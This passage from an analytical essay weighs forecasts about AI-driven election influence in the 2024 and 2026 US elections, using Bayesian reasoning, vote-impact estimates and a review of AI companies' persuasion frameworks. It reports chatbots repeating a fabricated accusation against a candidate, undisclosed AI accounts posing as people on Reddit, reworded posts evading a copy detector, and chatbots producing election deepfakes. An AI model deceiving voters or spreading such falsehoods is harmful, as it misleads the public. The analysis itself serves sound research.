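If any of these fails, cheap accounts won't have a large effect. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms "conditional claims that may materialize" and say the outcome depends on platforms, markets and politicians.

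### How well each premise holds up

Operators can already make content cheaply. The fake news site DCWeekly more than doubled its output after adopting AI. Several chatbots that election researchers tested in 2026 produced realistic photos of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox, according to an Atlantic passage in Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026). Lower costs also seem to have attracted new operators. Matishak (2026) reports in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* that US officials told Congress AI tools had widened the range of groups running influence campaigns to include Hezbollah and others with fewer resources.

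In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) accept that AI makes false stories cheaper to produce but doubt that this matters much. False stories were already free and plentiful, yet most people consumed very few of them. A small group of strong partisans and people with little trust in institutions consumed most of them and had no trouble finding them. A larger supply doesn't increase demand or the time people have to read.

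This is a good objection to forecasts of a flood of fake articles, but swarms would also supply accounts that talk to people. Simon, Altay and Mercier mention chatbots that pose as people, form relationships and later pass on misinformation, but only in a footnote, where they set the idea aside as "entirely speculative". It is less speculative now that researchers have run undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit, although nobody has shown that such relationships work at scale.

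Schroeder and colleagues point out that agents can vary their wording, pictures and posting times, which could make them harder to detect. In the planted Telegram campaigns, rewording alone was enough to evade a detector of copied text. But posts by agents that run on one model may still be similar in meaning, as the simulated agents' posts were, and platforms also see logins and devices. Because we don't know what share of campaigns platforms catch, we can't tell from the failure of published campaigns whether such agents would escape detection.

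Detection may also come too late. On 20 October 2026, a day after early voting began in Texas, a month-old X account posted two fake videos accusing James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. Researchers attributed them to Storm-1516, the Russian operation behind the stories about Zelenskyy's luxury purchases. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that X had suspended the account by late the next day. By then one of the videos had about 857,000 views.

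That number supports the premise about reach, but AI probably wasn't the main reason for that reach. Fifteen accounts that Darren Linvill flagged as bots shared the post immediately. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos, and one of them had previously solicited paid partnerships. The operators probably used AI to swap the actors' faces, but they relied on people with existing audiences to spread the result. This fits Simon, Altay and Mercier's view that the bottleneck is reaching people rather than making content.

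Chatbots could offer a way around that bottleneck. The morning after the videos appeared, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot about the false accusation, and all three repeated it. Jessica Brandt argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that this helped the claim reach a much broader audience than any social media post could.

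Brandt gives no count of the people who asked a chatbot about Talarico, and there may have been few. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. In the query data it describes, people mostly asked chatbots political reference questions, such as when the election was. To see the false claim, someone would have had to ask about an accusation against one candidate, probably before reliable reports had appeared.

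Experiments show that one conversation can shift opinions, but a swarm would also rely on the appearance of agreement. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, so many apparently independent accounts could persuade someone whom a single message wouldn't. But Linvill told NPR that "it is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever," though he thinks operators can reinforce what people already believe.

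None of the persuasion experiments in the previous section tested the effect of many AI accounts supporting the same position. Researchers could show volunteers a copy of a social media feed in which 0, 5 or 50 AI accounts support the same policy, then tell them afterwards which accounts were artificial. If 50 accounts were no more persuasive than five, the case for expecting swarms to be especially persuasive would be much weaker. Researchers should also measure whether people intend to vote. Lisa Kaplan, who founded the threat intelligence company Alethea, told NPR that posts just before an election are meant less to change views than to affect turnout by stirring anger or fear.

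The last premise is the hardest to test, because opponents can use AI too and journalists can use it to improve reliable news. Simon, Altay and Mercier cite an estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to shift the balance toward misinformation. The multiple is large because misinformation is a small share of what people view. If 2 of every 100 items people view are misleading, a 49% rise in views of those 2 adds 0.98 views, the same as a 1% rise in views of the other 98.

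But reading an extra article about the weather doesn't correct a lie about a candidate, so a view of one doesn't cancel a view of the other. Schroeder and colleagues say manipulators also have an advantage, since outrage spreads well and honest campaigners can't impersonate people. They expect platforms to respond half-heartedly, because fake accounts raise the engagement figures that bring in revenue, but think platforms would intervene if fake accounts started to drive users away. How much of a swarm's effect would remain after all this is unknown.

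### Scoring the warnings about 2024

Before the 2024 elections, experts warned that deepfakes could mislead voters, change their decisions or stop them from voting. The fact-checking site PolitiFact reported that sixteen American states passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns, and concluded that the expected surge of deepfakes never came.

According to VICE, the Alan Turing Institute in London also found almost no evidence that AI had affected the European elections it studied. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) write that the predicted outsized effects did not happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. Harvard's Ash Center was more cautious, calling it "unclear" whether any of the many known cases had a real effect.

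Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content about elections, politics and social issues made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated around that year's major elections. This is one of the few figures with a denominator, though it is a share of rated items rather than of posts or views. The true share could be higher if fact-checkers failed to recognise some AI content or never looked at it.

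These findings bear on three different predictions, which the warnings tended to run together:

| Prediction | What would make it checkable | What happened in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns and operators will use AI | Almost any clear example | They did |
| AI misinformation will flood platforms | A stated share of posts or views | Under 1% of what Meta's fact-checkers rated |
| AI will change votes or turnout | A stated number of votes, and a way to measure it | No convincing measurement either way |

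The prediction that came true was the easiest to satisfy. Most warnings about votes were that AI "could" or "may" change them, with no number or place specified, so no result could have proved them wrong.

In one of the best-known incidents, a robocall with a fake Joe Biden voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the Democratic primary. The incident was at least specific enough to study. The Ash Center says the call didn't appear to make much difference. Lai and colleagues argue that voter suppression is one of the more measurable harms because it is illegal, leaves official records and has a definite outcome. Researchers could ask people whether they had planned to vote, what information they had relied on and whether they voted.

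The warnings may have partly worked, as their defenders could argue, by prompting new laws and better safeguards. But a forecast defended this way can't be tested unless the forecaster says beforehand which safeguards would be enough to prevent the harm. For example, "AI will keep 10,000 people from voting unless phone companies block fake robocalls" is conditional but can still be checked.

### Scoring the 2026 midterms

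The US midterms of November 2026 were a stronger test than the 2024 elections because campaigns used far more AI. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount, which would put the 2024 figure below about $62,000. Better tracking of AI ads could explain some of the growth, though hardly all of it. The absence of a visible effect in 2024 is therefore weak evidence about the effect of heavy AI advertising.

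These were mostly ordinary campaign advertisements rather than influence operations, but the arguments about their effect have the same weaknesses. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads, and Republicans lost both chambers of Congress. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his race. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) states in its headline, without qualification, that the ads had no effect on voters. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) is more cautious and quotes experts who think the real harm may have been to trust.

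Ads can narrow a party's loss without preventing it, and Talarico might have won by more without the fake videos. Campaigns may also advertise most where they expect to struggle, which would make effective ads look ineffective. The results do rule out an effect large enough to outweigh everything that favoured the Democrats, but few forecasters had predicted one that large.

Forecasts for the 2026 midterms were no more precise than those for 2024. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) appeared a month before the vote. Its headline would be true after almost any result, because AI disinformation can be a threat without doing damage. The chatbot tests that Political Wire quotes under the headline "The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms" support only the premise that content is cheap to produce.

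The monitoring company Open Measures made a somewhat better forecast. In its report *After the Vote*, Jared Holt recalls that the company's pre-election briefing named interventions by federal officials and their allies as an important factor in whether online threats would lead to disruption offline. Officials intervened with measures including lawsuits and a record number of election monitors, but they did much less than some activists wanted, and no disruption followed. This outcome fits the forecast, but disruption would have fitted it too, unless the briefing also said how much intervention would be enough to lead to disruption.

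Holt also reports that rumours of election fraud, which thousands of accounts were spreading on election day, faded markedly after Donald Trump told The New York Times that he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. One statement by a president may have had more effect than all those posts, which is roughly what Simon and Altay mean by traditional sources of influence. This is a single case, though, and other events that week may have contributed.

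### What "no evidence of impact" is worth

People often dismiss such findings by saying that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence. That is wrong as a general rule. If a large effect would almost certainly have come to light, silence is good evidence that there wasn't one. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, shows how good:

probability of impact after silence = (prior × missed) / (prior × missed + (1 − prior) × quiet)

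Here "prior" is the probability of a large impact before anyone investigated, "missed" is the probability that investigators would find nothing if there was a large impact, and "quiet" is the probability that they would find nothing if there wasn't. Suppose the prior is 20% and investigators report a large impact 5% of the time when there is none, so "quiet" is 95%.

| Chance that investigators would notice a large impact | Probability of a large impact after they find nothing |
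|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 11.6% |
| 10% | 19.1% |

If an AI-driven influence operation during an election had a 90% chance of being noticed, finding none is strong evidence that there wasn't one. If the chance was only 10%, someone who was worried before the election has little reason to worry less.

The chance of noticing an effect depends mainly on its size. Observers noticed Călin Georgescu's surge in Romania within hours, even though investigators still disagree about its cause. But researchers would need about 157,000 people in each group of a simple randomised experiment to reliably detect a half-point change in vote share in an evenly divided electorate. An ordinary post-election survey would almost certainly miss a change that small, yet half a point can decide a close race.

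The lack of reported effects after 2024 is strong evidence against the dramatic forecasts but very weak evidence against small effects, so both camps could feel vindicated.

Failing to find an effect in several elections is stronger evidence against a large impact than failing to find one in a single election, provided each election gives investigators an independent chance to notice. Suppose we start with a 20% probability that AI operations have a large impact on every major election, and that investigators would have a 50% chance of noticing such an impact each time. If they notice nothing in four elections, the probability falls to under 2%. But if investigators always miss the effect for the same reason, such as having no data on who saw what, finding nothing in four elections is hardly more informative than finding nothing in one.

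What the investigators were looking for also matters. Matishak reports that a classified American review found no evidence that any foreign adversary "successfully interfered" in the 2024 presidential election, though Russia, Iran and China all ran influence campaigns. Speaking to reporters in October 2026, Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, used "interference" for the mechanics of voting and "influence" for everything aimed at voters' minds. If the review used the words the same way, its main finding is little evidence about persuasion, because the investigators could have ruled out hacked voting machines without asking whether anyone believed a fake video.

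In some ways investigators were less likely to notice an impact in 2026 than in 2024. In 2024 intelligence agencies sometimes issued public statements about foreign threats more than once a week. Matishak reports that in 2026 officials planned no further public warnings before the vote. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes weaker cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?*, the Trump administration had scaled back its efforts against foreign disinformation. A lack of reported impact in 2026 should therefore change the estimate less than it would if investigators were looking and publishing as much as before.

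### Multiplying accounts by views by effect

Forecasters can also start from an operation's size and work towards votes:

votes changed = accounts × views by voters per account × votes changed per view × share of changes that last until polling day

The ranges below are illustrative guesses for one operation in one national election. The middle value is the geometric mean of the low and high values, so the ratio of high to middle equals the ratio of middle to low.

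| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1,000 | 3,200 | 10,000 | IntelEye's working accounts and the total it bought |
| Views by voters per account | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Most known accounts get little response; a few do very well |
| Votes changed per view | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | No direct measurement; the high value is twice Chen and colleagues' cautious figure for an unskippable video |
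| Share that lasts | 6% | 19% | 60% | Follow-ups after about a month, and a guess at three months |

The middle values give about 60 votes. The four low values give 0.06 votes and the four high values give 60,000, a million times as many. For comparison, Trump won Wisconsin by about 22,700 votes in 2016. An alarmed writer and a sceptical one could each choose defensible inputs from this table and reach opposite conclusions.

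Multiplying all the extremes exaggerates the uncertainty, because the four inputs are unlikely to all be at their limits together. Suppose that each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, that the inputs are independent and that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The 90% range for the result is then about 2 to 2,300 votes, which still spans a factor of about 1,450.

Better evidence would narrow the range by very different amounts, depending on which input it concerned:

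| What researchers learn exactly | High end of the range divided by the low end |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,450 |
| Number of accounts | 1,000 |
| Views by voters per account | 280 |
| Votes changed per view | 280 |
| Both views and votes changed per view | 26 |

Companies most often announce the number of accounts, but knowing it exactly would barely help a forecast. The number of people who saw the 200 data-centre accounts would have been far more useful than the total of 200,000, but X did not publish it.

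Under this formula, using AI to run more accounts doesn't necessarily change more votes. If an operator runs ten times as many accounts but people have the same amount of attention, each account might get a tenth of the views, and the number of votes changed would stay the same. This example puts numbers on Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument. To estimate AI's contribution, a forecaster has to calculate the votes changed with and without AI and take the difference.

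For the Talarico video, a measured view count replaces two of the guesses. If a tenth of its 857,000 views came from Texan voters, the same range of effects implies 1 to 86 votes from the first day. Brandt writes in the Council on Foreign Relations article that more than 850,000 "people" viewed the video, but NPR's figure counts views, and one person can account for several. The true effect could still be larger than this estimate, because a sexual accusation may sway more people than an average post, and some voters will have heard it from chatbots, friends or news reports.

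The formula also counts a person's hundredth exposure the same as the first, although a few heavy users may account for most views, as they did in 2016. It can't represent how the effect of one post depends on the number of other accounts that seem to agree. It also leaves out harassment that drives a journalist out of public life, and loss of trust among people who merely hear that bots are everywhere. Schroeder and colleagues warn about both, and each would need its own outcome and estimate.

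### Eight things a forecast should state

A forecast that avoids the problems above would state eight things:

1. A defined outcome that somebody can check. "Democracy will suffer" can fit any result, while "turnout in these ten counties will fall by at least one point" can't.
2. The baseline without AI. Russia ran fake accounts long before ChatGPT, so only the difference from what operators would have achieved anyway belongs to AI.
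3. Error rates for every detector involved. A reported rise in AI accounts may otherwise come from false positives or from a change in the detector.
4. Denominators. A thousand fake posts are a large share of a village forum and a negligible share of X.
5. Measured exposure. Posts that only other fake accounts saw can't have persuaded anyone.
6. A counterfactual for the people exposed. Election results alone don't provide one.
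7. A date. Without one, a forecast that hasn't come true can always come true later.
8. A result that would count against the forecast. Forecasters who name it beforehand can't reinterpret a quiet election afterwards.

Few forecasts could meet all eight criteria, and a warning that meets only some of them may still be worth hearing. A government shouldn't wait for a randomised trial before telling phone companies to block fake robocalls. But readers should rely less on a forecast's numbers when it meets fewer of the criteria.

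Schroeder and colleagues are a suitable test case for alarmed forecasts, and Simon, Altay and Mercier for sceptical ones, because both groups argue carefully.

| Standard | Schroeder and colleagues | Simon, Altay and Mercier |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Define a swarm precisely, but most harms only loosely | Predict "modest" effects without a number |
| Baseline | Use Russia's 2016 operation as an example | Use low consumption of misinformation before generative AI |
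| Error rates | Call for audited detectors; give no rates | Give none |
| Denominator | None for AI accounts | Misinformation as a share of what people read |
| Exposure | Cite only the 2016 data | Cite several studies from before generative AI |
| Counterfactual | None for swarms | Borrow from experiments on political advertising |
| Date | "The next few years" | None |
| Contrary result | None | AI raising misinformation's appeal 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news |

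The sceptics have better evidence, largely because they predict that a familiar process will continue and can use existing data on it. That advantage disappears if AI changes the process. Their data can't show what happens when AI accounts hold conversations, which is the most distinctive part of the swarm argument. The sceptics also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with strong news media.

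In their 2016 example, Schroeder and colleagues write that 1% of users saw 70% of the Russian operation's content, but Eady and colleagues' 70% was a share of exposures. The slip is small, but anyone who used Schroeder and colleagues' version to estimate how much one heavy user saw would get the wrong answer.

Both sides could make competing forecasts. For example, the alarmed side could predict that by the end of 2028, AI-run accounts will receive at least 1% of all views of political posts on a major platform during a national election, and that hiding those accounts will change voting intentions by at least half a percentage point. The sceptical side would predict that one or both figures will be lower.

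A platform that finds a suspected network could test this before removing the accounts. It could hide their posts from a randomly chosen half of users for a week, then survey both halves. The researchers wouldn't be deceiving anyone themselves, but they would leave half the users exposed for longer than necessary, and an ethics committee might reasonably refuse to allow that during an election. The test would also cover only networks the platform had found. Even so, it would measure exposure and provide a real counterfactual, and a large platform has enough users to detect a difference of half a point.

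### How AI companies' safety frameworks treat persuasion

The largest AI companies publish frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's framework included persuasion from December 2023 until April 2025, when the company removed it and said it would deal with the risk through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025, so the two companies entered 2026 disagreeing about whether such frameworks should cover persuasion.

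Each approach supplies a different part of the evidence. OpenAI's investigations produce dated cases and grades on the Breakout Scale, which are evidence about accounts and, more weakly, about reach, but not about persuasion. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns models that could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing additional harm on a severe scale. "Additional" implies a comparison with a world without the model, which is the right baseline. But the threshold does not define "substantially" or "severe" numerically, so two evaluators could disagree about whether the same results show that a model has reached it.

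Schroeder and colleagues want the leading companies to submit their models to standardised persuasion "stress-tests". In the estimate above, perfect knowledge of the effect per view would reduce the uncertainty from a factor of 1,450 to a factor of 280. A real test would reduce it less, but it would be more useful if it showed people short posts they could scroll past, included human-written messages for comparison and surveyed participants again a month later. The company would have to say before the test what result would make it restrict the model.

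Companies also need to test whether their safeguards work. Brennan Center researchers examined popular chatbots between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but that most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the content themselves. Such tests show what a user can get from a chatbot, but not how many people would see the result or believe it.

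If companies test only their own hosted models, they will miss the open-weight models behind the agent campaigns of 2026. Independent testers could run the same test on open-weight models with their safeguards removed, and they wouldn't need the developers' cooperation.
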